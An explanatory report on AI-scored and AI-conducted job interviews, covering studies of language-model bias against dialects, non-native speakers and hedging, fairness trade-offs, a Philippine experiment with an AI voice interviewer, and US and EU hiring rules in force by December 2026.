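*Gender differences in language*, a page from the chat-interview company Sapia.ai, cites research that predicted people's gender from their social media posts with over 91% accuracy. Interview answers probably reveal less, because everyone responds to the same questions. In the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, the words alone predicted gender fairly well. But a scorer can have this information without using it, so we can't judge how biased the scores are from how much a transcript reveals.

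### Indian and British job seekers

Rao and colleagues compared scores for real interview transcripts from India and the UK. Job seekers recorded answers to five general questions, including "Tell me about yourself". Whisper transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names of people, cities and institutions with labels such as "Person X". GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 then scored each transcript from 1 to 5 on four measures.

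Technical problems with some recordings left 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. GPT-4o scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower on all four measures, and Gemini did so on three. The published test statistics imply the following chances that a random UK transcript would outscore a random Indian one, counting ties as half. With no gap, the chance would be 50%.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash 1.5 | UK lead after allowing for language features (points) |
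|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

The last column comes from a regression that controlled for variety of vocabulary, sentence length, reading ease, and the use of hedging and assertive words. Since the UK transcripts still scored higher, Rao and colleagues suggest that the models rate Western ways of answering more highly.

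The regression is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't control for several other differences between the groups. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half the UK participants were 30 or older. Someone with ten years of work experience has more good stories to choose from, which would explain why the gap was largest for storytelling. The regression also omits how long people spoke, and its measure of sentence length depends partly on where Whisper put the full stops.

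A score is biased when equally good people get different scores because of their group. Booth and colleagues point out that a measurement showing men to be taller on average isn't biased. A gap in scores combines any real difference in the answers with any bias in the scoring. If the UK answers deserved 0.3 more points for hireability, bias would account for only 0.14 of the 0.44-point gap. If the answers were equally good, bias would account for the whole gap. Rao and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores, and human ratings could have shared any bias in those scores.

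In a separate test, Rao and colleagues kept quality equal by giving each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, one for each combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of region or caste. Gender had a small effect on two measures, but it wasn't significant in follow-up comparisons.

Only the name changed, so any reliable difference in scores would have been evidence of bias. But the test can't explain the gap between the countries, because every version had an Indian name and the same Indian speaker's words. GPT-4o may still give candidates lower scores for how they talk, even if their names have little effect.

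### The same answer in different words

To find out whether wording matters, researchers need answers that are equally good but worded differently. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a résumé that met a job's requirements. They reworded it and added signs of race and gender to make equally good versions, and they added or removed qualifications to make clearly better or worse ones.

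The same method would work for interviews. A tester could write an answer that covers three points in a rubric, express it in both Indian and British English, and then write a third version that leaves out one of the points. A good scorer should give the first two versions the same score and the third a lower one.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* ran a similar test on hedging, or softening statements with words such as "I think" or "perhaps". Seven language models scored hedged and confident versions of the same interview answers. The hedged versions averaged 2.61 out of 5, about 20% lower than the confident versions' 3.28. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored.) The models' comments also differed. Comments from Llama 70B included praise for clarity in 8 of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones.

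The penalty for hedging may slightly disadvantage women, who hedge a little more than men. In one study cited in the paper, women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of about half a hedge in a 300-word answer. If the hedged versions contained five extra hedges and each lowered the score equally, women would score about 0.07 points lower than men on average. The gap would be about 0.16 points if the models penalised only verbs such as "think" and "believe", which women used 11 times per 1,000 words and men 7 times.

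Real interviews may show even less of an effect. Rao and colleagues found no significant link between hedging and scores in their transcripts, perhaps because people who naturally hedge do so less heavily than in the rewritten answers. The two studies also used different models, and those in the hedging study were mostly small. The paired answers in that study may not have been equally good either, since "I think it worked" is arguably weaker evidence of success than "it worked". The hedging study gives good reason to worry for candidates who hedge heavily, but it doesn't reliably measure how much women lose as a group.

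*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, based only on their dialect. Training the models with human feedback made their open statements about African Americans more positive but did not remove this prejudice.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same meaning. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions scored higher on articulation and sophistication, with a medium-sized gap on articulation. The gaps were generally larger when the models rated the two versions together, growing by about half on average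 for DeepSeek-V3.

This gives employers a reason to score each transcript on its own instead of asking a model which of two candidates is better. But tweets could exaggerate the problem because they contain slang and unusual spellings, whereas people speak more formally in interviews and speech recognition uses standard spelling. The people who rewrote the tweets may also have made them clearer. In the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, Black and Hispanic candidates scored higher than others on the text-only tool, so such a gap isn't inevitable.

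Second-language speakers face a similar risk. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared ratings of matching emails written by native speakers and learners of Japanese. Japanese raters gave the learners lower scores for fluency, status (roughly, how competent the writer seems) and solidarity (how likeable). Six language models did too, though they marked learners down less than people did on solidarity. Unlike the human raters, the models also rated learners differently depending on their first language.

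A lower fluency score may be reasonable for a job that involves writing to Japanese customers, but a lower status score is harder to justify because it means treating mistakes in a second language as evidence about the person. Someone scoring an interview for "clarity" and "problem solving" could make the same error by letting awkward grammar affect both scores.

### The direction of bias can change

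Other models may favour different groups. Studies of résumés, which are easier to alter than interviews, have found some bias towards men and some towards women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked them to act as either a recruiter or a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the model recommended lower pay for women, but it was more likely to hire them.

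Some of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested favoured Black and female candidates for certain jobs, including software engineering. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-White candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language, and that others penalised them when it emphasised cultural fit. An employer that changes the model, the prompt or the advertisement can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

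### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Even an employer with an unbiased scorer may have to choose between two kinds of fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 56 in group A and 44 in group B would do it well. The interview is equally accurate for both groups, in that 80% of those who pass and 20% of those who fail would do the job well. For this to be true, 60 people from group A and 40 from group B must pass. Group B's selection rate is then 0.67 times group A's, which is below four-fifths.

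The employer could instead pass 50 people from each group. It would have to reject ten people from A who had passed and accept ten from B who had failed. If it chose them at random, the expected results would be:

| | Same standard for everyone | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: passes | 60 | 50 |
| Group A: passes who would do well | 48 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Group B: passes | 40 | 50 |
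| Group B: passes who would do well | 32 (80%) | 34 (68%) |
| Good workers among all who pass | 80 | 74 |

A pass is now weaker evidence that someone in group B would do the job well, and a fail is weaker evidence that someone in group A would not, since 32% of those who fail in group A would have done it well. A better interview couldn't remove the conflict. If half of each group passed, and a pass and a fail each meant the same in both groups, the groups would have to contain the same number of good workers, but group A contains 56 and group B contains 44.

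Booth and colleagues distinguish several ideas of fair distribution, two of which apply here. People who want equal selection rates appeal to equality, meaning that each group should get the same share of opportunities. They may add that unequal schooling caused the difference between the groups and that employers shouldn't reinforce it. People who want a score to mean the same for everyone appeal to equity, which here means rewarding people in proportion to merit. They can point to the ten people in group A who lost a place despite passing the interview.

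The difference between 56 and 44 may not be real. Employers usually judge who does a job well from supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may underrate group B. If the groups actually contain equal numbers of good workers, an employer can have both equal selection rates and equal accuracy. If the difference is real, the employer has to choose between them, and more data can't settle that choice.

### Ways to reduce bias in text scoring

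Removing names and other identity words is easy and prevents a scorer from reacting to them directly. But the gap between the Indian and UK transcripts remained after Rao and colleagues removed them. Deleting more words also removes evidence. If a candidate organised a conference for a society of women engineers, the employer can cut "women" and keep the achievement, but a story about returning from maternity leave may make no sense if the mention of leave is cut.

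If a model scores candidates from a list of words and phrases, a developer can also drop those that predict a candidate's group. This can make the scores agree less with human ratings, as Booth and colleagues found. Agreement may have fallen partly because the model no longer copied the raters' bias, but some phrases probably reveal both gender and ability. For instance, "I managed a team" could be more common among men and still be good evidence that a candidate can do a manager's job.

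Dropping phrases is much harder with a language model that reads the whole transcript. An alternative is to have one model extract the evidence for each point in the rubric and another score only that evidence. Sapia.ai's researchers expected measures based on a clear rubric to contain less information about gender than the raw answers do. An employer can check this by training models to predict gender from each and comparing their accuracy. The extraction step needs checking too, because a model that overlooks evidence in unfamiliar phrasing would introduce bias before scoring begins.

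Developers can also adjust the training to make groups' scores more equal. HireVue, for example, penalizes score differences between groups, but the scores then lose some of their agreement with human raters. If the groups' answers really differ in quality, the penalty can make the scores less accurate. It also works only for groups that the developer has identified in the training data, so it may not help second-language speakers or people from poorer families.

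Kondapally and colleagues tried a more targeted adjustment, training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap on about half of the 12 traits but widened it on others. Results were also mixed when the model compared tweets side by side. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the instruction's wording and from one run to the next. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which simple instructions like this stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job.

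Developers could also give the scorer each candidate's group and let it adjust. Booth and colleagues describe a study of college admissions in which an algorithm given applicants' race could have admitted more Black students without lowering average grades. They add that US law forbids employers to adjust scores by group.

Whatever a developer tries, somebody has to check the scores by group afterwards, and comparing averages isn't enough. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that demographic signals had no significant average effect on a model's scores for freelancers, but that the model weighed qualities such as experience differently for different groups. For example, if each year of experience adds 0.2 points for group A, starting from 2, and 0.1 points for group B, starting from 2.5, candidates with five years of experience score 3 in both groups, but those with ten years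 score 4 in group A and 3.5 in group B. If most candidates have about five years of experience, the averages will look equal even though the most experienced candidates in group B are losing places to equally experienced candidates in group A.

A useful check therefore compares pass rates at the employer's actual pass mark and, where possible, how well the scores predict job performance in each group. An employer needs about 390 candidates from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a score gap of 0.2 standard deviations, and it may never have recorded candidates' class or first language. Vendors can combine data from many employers, but this may hide a problem in a particular job.

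Testing a system with matched answers requires no personal data and far fewer people than comparing real applicants' scores. An employer could take 50 real answers, have speakers of the relevant dialects reword them, and ask people who know the job to confirm that each pair is equally good. If the scores within pairs differ consistently, the wording is responsible. This test wouldn't detect a biased question or a rubric that rewards experiences only some candidates have had, so the employer would still need to compare real applicants' scores.

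## What changes when a machine also asks the questions?

A transcript depends on the interviewer as well as the candidate. If the interviewer doesn't ask the web designer how colleagues learned about the new schedule, the transcript won't include the answer, and even a fair scoring system can't take it into account. An AI interviewer could make such gaps rarer by covering the same topics with everyone, or more common by failing to follow up when an answer needs it.

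The best evidence comes from Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter asked the questions, and a human recruiter always made the hiring decision. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, unlike the study by Avery and colleagues, which compared two kinds of scorer on the same interviews.

### More offers and more people starting work

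PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance, hires call-centre staff for 43 client companies in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, 67,056 of them eligible, for jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. An experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent called Anna, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

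Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which lists up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and experience, and leaves room for follow-up questions. Each AI call opened with a statement that the voice was artificial and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter weighed the interview and the test together.

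In a survey of the firm's recruiters after the experiment, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower quality, and only 15% predicted that they would lead to more offers.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

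These figures include everyone assigned to each interviewer, even applicants who refused to talk to the AI or whose call failed, so the AI's lead doesn't come from leaving them out. The lead in offers has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points after allowing for differences between recruiters, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about ten more offers, ten more people who started work and eight more who were still there a month later. Roughly a third of people with offers never started, so ten extra offers would normally lead to only about seven extra starters. Most of the gain in starters therefore came from making more offers, and the rest came from a larger share of offers leading to a job.

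Among people who started work, 82% stayed a month in both groups. The "higher retention" in the first month comes from a larger share of applicants starting work, not from starters staying longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies a 6% gain in retention to candidates who had started the job, but in the paper the 6% refers to everyone who accepted an offer.

In *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, a Chicago Booth Review video from November 2026, Jabarian says that in later data the AI group's advantage in retention lasted up to four months and the two groups of employees didn't differ in productivity. Jabarian and Henkel's latest revision of the paper, from September 2026, also reports no decline in productivity. Productivity is a useful check on retention, since people may stay in a call-centre job only because they have no other offer. But there is no sign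 that the AI interviews found better workers, and the firm seems to have hired more people of about the same quality.

The 12% increase in offers suits PSG, which makes an offer to anyone above a quality bar because its clients always need staff. An employer with five vacancies can't make more offers in the same way. It would gain only if AI interviews helped it choose better people for those five jobs, and it has little reason to expect that, because people hired through AI and human interviews were equally productive.

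PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and the researchers registered their plans before the experiment began. Google Cloud's research programme was among Jabarian's funders. On August 1, 2025, after the study was complete but before the August version of the paper, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG as Chief AI Economist, along with a renewed five-year research partnership that gives access to future data. These ties give Jabarian some reason to prefer the favourable reading of the offer and employment figures, though they don't make the figures themselves less credible.

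### Did the recruiters hear the candidates?

The recruiters had audio recordings as well as transcripts, so the experiment is not evidence about judging people by their words alone. The trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), states that a recruiter reviews both before deciding, as does the 2026 video. Chicago Booth's written summary mentions only transcripts, which could easily mislead readers.

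Recruiters had good reason to listen to the recordings, though a busy one might skim the transcript and play only thirty seconds. Spoken English was one of the four things they had to assess, alongside experience, salary expectations and the risk that the person would soon leave. The experiment therefore supports letting software conduct the interview while people judge it later with access to the recording. It can't show whether a text-only scorer would have chosen the same people.

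Recruiters reviewed only those human-led interviews they had conducted themselves, but they took no part in the AI-led interviews they reviewed. The two groups therefore differ both in who asked the questions and in whether the recruiter met the candidate live or through a record. Walk-in applicants, about a quarter of the total, also met human recruiters in person but spoke to the AI by phone. The extra offers could come from better questions, from recruiters judging candidates they hadn't met, or from both.

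Earlier research on the interview medium suggests that distance alone should have lowered ratings, since interviewees tend to get higher ratings from people who meet them, which makes the AI's lead more impressive. But a recruiter who has spent fifteen minutes with a dull or irritating applicant may mark them down when a recruiter reading about the interview later wouldn't. The firm could settle this by having some recruiters judge recordings of interviews their colleagues conducted.

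Recruiters scored walk-in applicants higher after AI interviews than after human ones, with averages of 2.01 and 1.90 on a three-point scale. The share with the top score was nearly the same, but 15% got the lowest score after AI interviews, compared with 28% after human ones. Most of that difference evidently went to the middle score.

Recruiters also relied less on the scores they gave to AI-led interviews. After allowing for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview and by 7.1 when the AI had. Recruiters gave slightly more weight to the language test after AI-led interviews. Perhaps they were less sure of their impressions when they hadn't conducted the interview themselves, so they gave more applicants the benefit of the doubt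 and relied more on the test.

Decisions also took longer when the person judging an interview had not conducted it. Among successful remote applicants, the typical wait for an interview was a few hours shorter with the AI, but the time from first contact to a decision was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human.

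AI-led interviews may not save money either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human-led interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while an AI-led one costs $1.30 to $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest price, the AI pays for itself after 8,475 interviews, and at the highest it never does. These are rough estimates based on another vendor's public prices. They include the time a recruiter spends conducting an interview but not the time spent reviewing one, which could offset much of the saving.

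### More consistent questions, or fewer early endings?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the results to what they call "controlled variance". Human interviewers get tired, run short of time and wander from the guide, so two equally good applicants may have quite different interviews. The AI keeps to the guide more closely but still adapts its questions to each applicant. For example, if an applicant mentions a gap in employment, both the AI and a human recruiter can ask about it, but the AI is more likely to return to the remaining topics afterwards.

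Removing differences in questioning could make an interviewer's impression a better guide to an applicant's suitability. Suppose the impression combines the applicant's suitability (variance 1), random variation in the answers (variance 1) and differences in questioning (variance 0.5). The impression then correlates with suitability at 1 ÷ √2.5, or about 0.63. Without the differences in questioning, the correlation would rise to 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

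The transcripts support part of this account. AI-led interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 in human-led ones. Half of the AI-led interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human-led ones. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned summary of a January 2026 version of the paper, reports that the AI also followed the expected order of topics more closely (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for human interviewers) and used wording closer to the guide's.

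But much of the difference in topics may simply reflect how often interviews ended early. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI did so in about 7%. A recruiter who learns early on that an applicant can't get to work has no need to ask about career goals. Interviews counted as comprehensive if they opened and closed naturally and covered at least eight topics with an engaged applicant. The shares that met this standard were much closer, at 42% for the AI and 39% for recruiters.

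Ending fewer interviews early could also lead to more offers. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off might have done well in the language test or suited a different site. Applicants in the AI group who reached the test scored slightly lower on average (3.15 out of 6, against 3.24), as we'd expect if fewer weak applicants had dropped out beforehand. If so, the AI's advantage comes partly from being able to continue these interviews without taking up a recruiter's time.

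Jabarian and Henkel also found that in human-led interviews, recruiters made more offers to applicants who had more exchanges with the interviewer and used more complex sentences. Recruiters made fewer offers to those who asked a lot of questions or often used listening signals such as "mm-hm". Applicants interviewed by the AI had more exchanges and used more complex sentences, and they asked fewer questions and used fewer listening signals.

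These are correlations, and some of them probably reflect the situation more than the applicant. People say "mm-hm" to show a person that they are listening, and they may see no point in doing so for software. An applicant who asks fewer questions may look better to a recruiter but leaves the interview knowing less about the job. If a text-only scorer was trained on human-led interviews and learned that "mm-hm" is a bad sign, applicants interviewed by an AI would gain points just because people say it less to software. Employers should check for this effect before ranking candidates from both kinds of interview on one list.

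Consistency also spreads mistakes. A recruiter who habitually asks a confusing question harms only the applicants that recruiter interviews, whereas an AI interviewer would ask it of all 40,000. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a conversation can be fluent while the questions are irrelevant or reward a communication style unrelated to the job.

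### Refusals, failures and complaints

About 5% of AI-led interviews ended because the applicant said they were unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed, for example by ending the call unexpectedly. Ordinary telephone problems affected about one call in ten with either kind of interviewer. Without the refusals and system failures, about 48% of the AI's interviews were comprehensive, so a more dependable system might have outperformed human interviewers by more.

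A 7% failure rate is hard to justify to applicants unless those whose calls fail promptly get another. It matters even more if failures are more common for some accents, as transcription errors are. One applicant told the firm that the AI sometimes didn't fully understand the replies. Problems with the audio, the questions or the AI came up in 10% of written comments from applicants interviewed by AI, but 13% of comments from those interviewed by people also mentioned problems.

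The firm invited 19,200 applicants to complete a survey about their experience, and 2,764 did. Applicants interviewed by the AI and those interviewed by people were about equally willing to recommend the firm (8.97 and 8.84 out of 10, respectively) and rated the fairness of the interview about the same, but they found the AI less natural.

The most striking difference was in reported gender discrimination. In the AI group, 3.30% (62 of 1,880) felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% (22 of 368) in the human group. At the AI group's rate, about 12 people in the human group would have reported discrimination, so the gap amounts to about ten people. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but this was one of many survey questions, and 86% of those invited never completed the survey.

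The reports may still plausibly reflect a real difference in treatment. A human recruiter can make a remark about childcare or take a condescending tone, and an AI that keeps to its guide is less likely to. But the question was about how applicants felt, and a human recruiter made the decision in both groups. A biased reviewer could still reject someone who felt well treated by the AI, and the applicant, who can't see the decision being made, would have little chance of noticing the bias.

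### Performing for a machine

Applicants in the Philippines knew that a person would judge them. In Lakhiwal's research at the University of Georgia, however, candidates who expected an AI evaluator embellished more, and explaining the scoring reduced this. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports that participants defended exaggerating as necessary in an unpredictable situation.

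The explanation that worked was non-technical. The researchers told one group that the AI would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. That group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator.

Candidates may use such a list to game the system by smiling more and planting keywords, which Lakhiwal acknowledges other research has found. An employer with a text-only system could try giving candidates an even simpler explanation, that only their words count. Candidates might then stop worrying about eye contact and concentrate on their answers, but they might equally recite a script, since nobody would hear that they were reading. The employer would need to test the explanation before relying on it.

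In these interviews, candidates recorded answers to fixed questions, with no follow-up on doubtful claims. A live interviewer, human or AI, can ask exactly what the candidate did, and an invented story usually gets harder to maintain with each question. Embellishment is therefore a much stronger argument against having candidates record answers for an unexplained algorithm than against having an AI ask good follow-up questions for a human judge.

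A different objection came up in Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025). The host, Hal Weitzman, suggested to Jabarian that people may relax with a bot because a bad interview hardly seems to matter. If so, the interview is a poor test for a job that consists of talking to customers. Employees hired through AI interviews were later no less productive in that job, which partly answers the objection. That result might not hold for a job in which the main difficulty is winning over wary people face to face.

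### Following the AI with a human interview

Weitzman also asked about chemistry and character, and Jabarian replied that it might be best to use an AI for part of the interview and a person for the rest. *Better Together* (2025), by Aka and colleagues, studies such a process, in which an AI interview comes before a human one.

The main argument for the combination is that more applicants get an interview. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and time for 50 human interviews. If it picks 50 at random, they will be about average as a group. Suppose it instead interviews all 1,000 by AI and picks the 50 with the highest scores. If those scores correlate with job performance at 0.24 (the figure for HireVue's models), the 50 would perform about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant. The human interviewers would then start with a stronger group, and applicants with thin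 résumés would have had at least one chance to talk.

A second interview also checks the first, provided that the interviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's score. An interviewer who already knows that the software ranked someone third may find reasons to agree. The second interview can catch a weak candidate whom the AI scored too high, but not a good one whom it scored too low, because that candidate never reaches the second stage. An employer could pass a few randomly chosen low scorers to the human interviewers to find out how often that happens.

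### Why did 78% choose the AI?

Of the applicants who got a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI, which seems to contradict other evidence. *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that impersonal AI interviewers are putting candidates off. All 19 disabled job seekers whom Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed viewed AI interviews negatively.

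The wording of the choice explains some of the preference for the AI. The scheduling page told applicants that they could have the AI interview whenever it suited them, but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. These people were applying to several call centres at once, so an earlier interview was more useful to them. Remote applicants who didn't respond got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose, so the question wasn't put neutrally. Among walk-in applicants, whom a recruiter asked in person, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of remote applicants. To measure a preference for the AI itself, the firm would have had to offer both interviewers at the same times.

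Attitudes toward AI played a smaller part. In the choice group, 77% of survey respondents who expected AI to affect them positively at work chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. Some in the second group may have chosen it because they could be interviewed sooner.

The promise of a human decision probably helped too. People who object to AI in hiring may be picturing software that rejects them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,919 participants judged hiring processes where the AI decided alone, made a suggestion to a human or screened applicants first. Their average intention to withdraw was 2.52 out of 5, a little below the midpoint, and it was higher among people who doubted the employer's right to decide this way (a correlation of −0.46 between withdrawal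 and perceived legitimacy). That suggests considerable unease but little outright refusal, although the employers were imaginary and participants had no real job opportunity to lose.

The interview format also matters. In an experiment by Avery and colleagues, recorded interviews drove away about half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued, far more than the 5% who refused to go on talking to Anna. A voice that replies makes an interview more like a conversation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites studies in which highly automated interviews differed from others in perceived fairness, sense of control and social presence (the feeling of dealing with somebody). Two-way communication is one possible reason. Adding an avatar's face might increase social presence, but it gives the candidate no more control over the conversation. The vendor Tenzo found candidates less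 satisfied when it tried avatars, so looking human may matter less than responding sensibly.

Choosing an AI interviewer over a person can count against applicants in a way they don't foresee. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the later tests, at 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. An employer that noticed these gaps could treat choosing the AI as a sign of lower ability. An able applicant who chose it because of a day job would then be rated slightly lower because of how others who chose it scored.

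Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and Reshidi modelled this choice using data from the same experiment. When the firm ignores the choice, applicants gain and the firm loses, because applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better and the firm hires more poor matches. When the firm uses the choice and applicants don't know it, hiring becomes more accurate, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Even when everyone understands what the choice reveals, weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment. In the simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall result. An employer that offers a choice for the applicants' benefit should therefore hide it from the people who make hiring decisions. PSG's recruiters couldn't see what remote applicants had chosen, but they knew what walk-in applicants had chosen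 because they had asked them.

The 78% and the reluctant job seekers may differ mostly because different people were available to answer. Everybody in the experiment had already applied for an entry-level job, and the invitation to those assigned an interviewer didn't mention AI, so nobody could have stayed away because of it. People who already have a job can ignore an employer known for AI interviews, but those who don't may feel that they can't really refuse, as Lakhiwal said of people applying to their dream company. If employed people do stay away, the employer loses them before the first call, and an experiment that begins with applicants can't count them.

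## What does the law require of employers and vendors?

Discrimination law applies to automated interviews because it governs how employers choose people, whatever tools they use. In the United States, the main federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (people aged 40 and over) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The European Union, a few American states and New York City also have rules specifically for AI in hiring. Some of these rules apply to software that analyses a face or a voice but not to software that analyses only a transcript.

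The table shows where the main rules stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Main duty in an automated interview | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination statutes | Don't discriminate; justify tests that screen out protected groups; accommodate disabled candidates | 1965 (Title VII), 1968 (age), 1992 (disability) |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Limits on decisions made solely by automated means | May 25, 2018 |
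| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Notice, explanation and consent | January 1, 2020 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, published results and notice | January 1, 2023 (enforced from July 5, 2023) |
| EU AI Act, ban on workplace emotion recognition | Don't infer emotions from biometric data | February 2, 2025 |
| California civil rights regulations | Don't discriminate through automated systems; keep records for four years | October 1, 2025 |
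| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Don't use AI that has a discriminatory effect; give notice | January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation after a rejection, and human review | January 1, 2027 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Notice and, in some cases, a right to opt out | January 1, 2027 |
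| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for recruitment | Risk management, data checks, human oversight and accuracy | December 2, 2027 |

The last date was originally August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Colorado's date could still be delayed if the state's attorney general doesn't finish the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), which also describes a federal task force for challenging state AI laws. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also cause a delay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

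### Notice and consent

The Illinois video-interview law is the one most clearly written for this technology. It applies when an employer filling a job based in Illinois asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. If an applicant asks the employer to delete the video, it must do so within 30 days.

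The law forbids using AI to evaluate anyone who hasn't consented, but it doesn't require the employer to offer those people another kind of interview. Someone who needs the job may therefore have little choice but to consent.

This law probably covers a text-only system that transcribes a video and scores the words, since the words come from the video, but probably not a typed chat or a phone call with a voice agent. An employer could therefore avoid these duties by turning off the camera, even though a text-only scorer would still have the same information.

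The 2026 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act is broader, covering AI used in recruitment and hiring, whatever the format. It makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to fail to give notice of its use. The notice clause refers to "an employee", a word that doesn't normally include applicants, although the purposes it covers include recruitment. The amendment leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

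New York City requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a covered tool on them. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Employers don't have to disclose what the tool leaves out, so candidates may never learn that it assesses only their words.

Colorado relies more on explanation after the fact. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer can give the required advance notice with a prominent link or posting near where people apply. If a tool "materially influences" a decision that goes against the candidate, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language what the tool did. The candidate can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used, but the list doesn't include the score.

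Software that only asks the questions may fall outside the Colorado law, which exempts tools that organise or present information for a person to review without producing a score, ranking or other inference that influences the outcome. An AI interviewer like Anna, the voice agent in the Philippine experiment, would be a borderline case. It passed recordings and transcripts to a recruiter, which looks exempt, but it also ended some interviews early when applicants failed a requirement, and that can affect whether they get the job.

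### Testing for bias

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two.

If the tool selects or classifies people, the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule. If it produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. Suppose 600 men and 400 women take an interview, and 280 men and 220 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 46.7% and 55%, so the men's impact ratio is 46.7 ÷ 55, or 0.85.

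The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has met its duty to audit. But that ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination.

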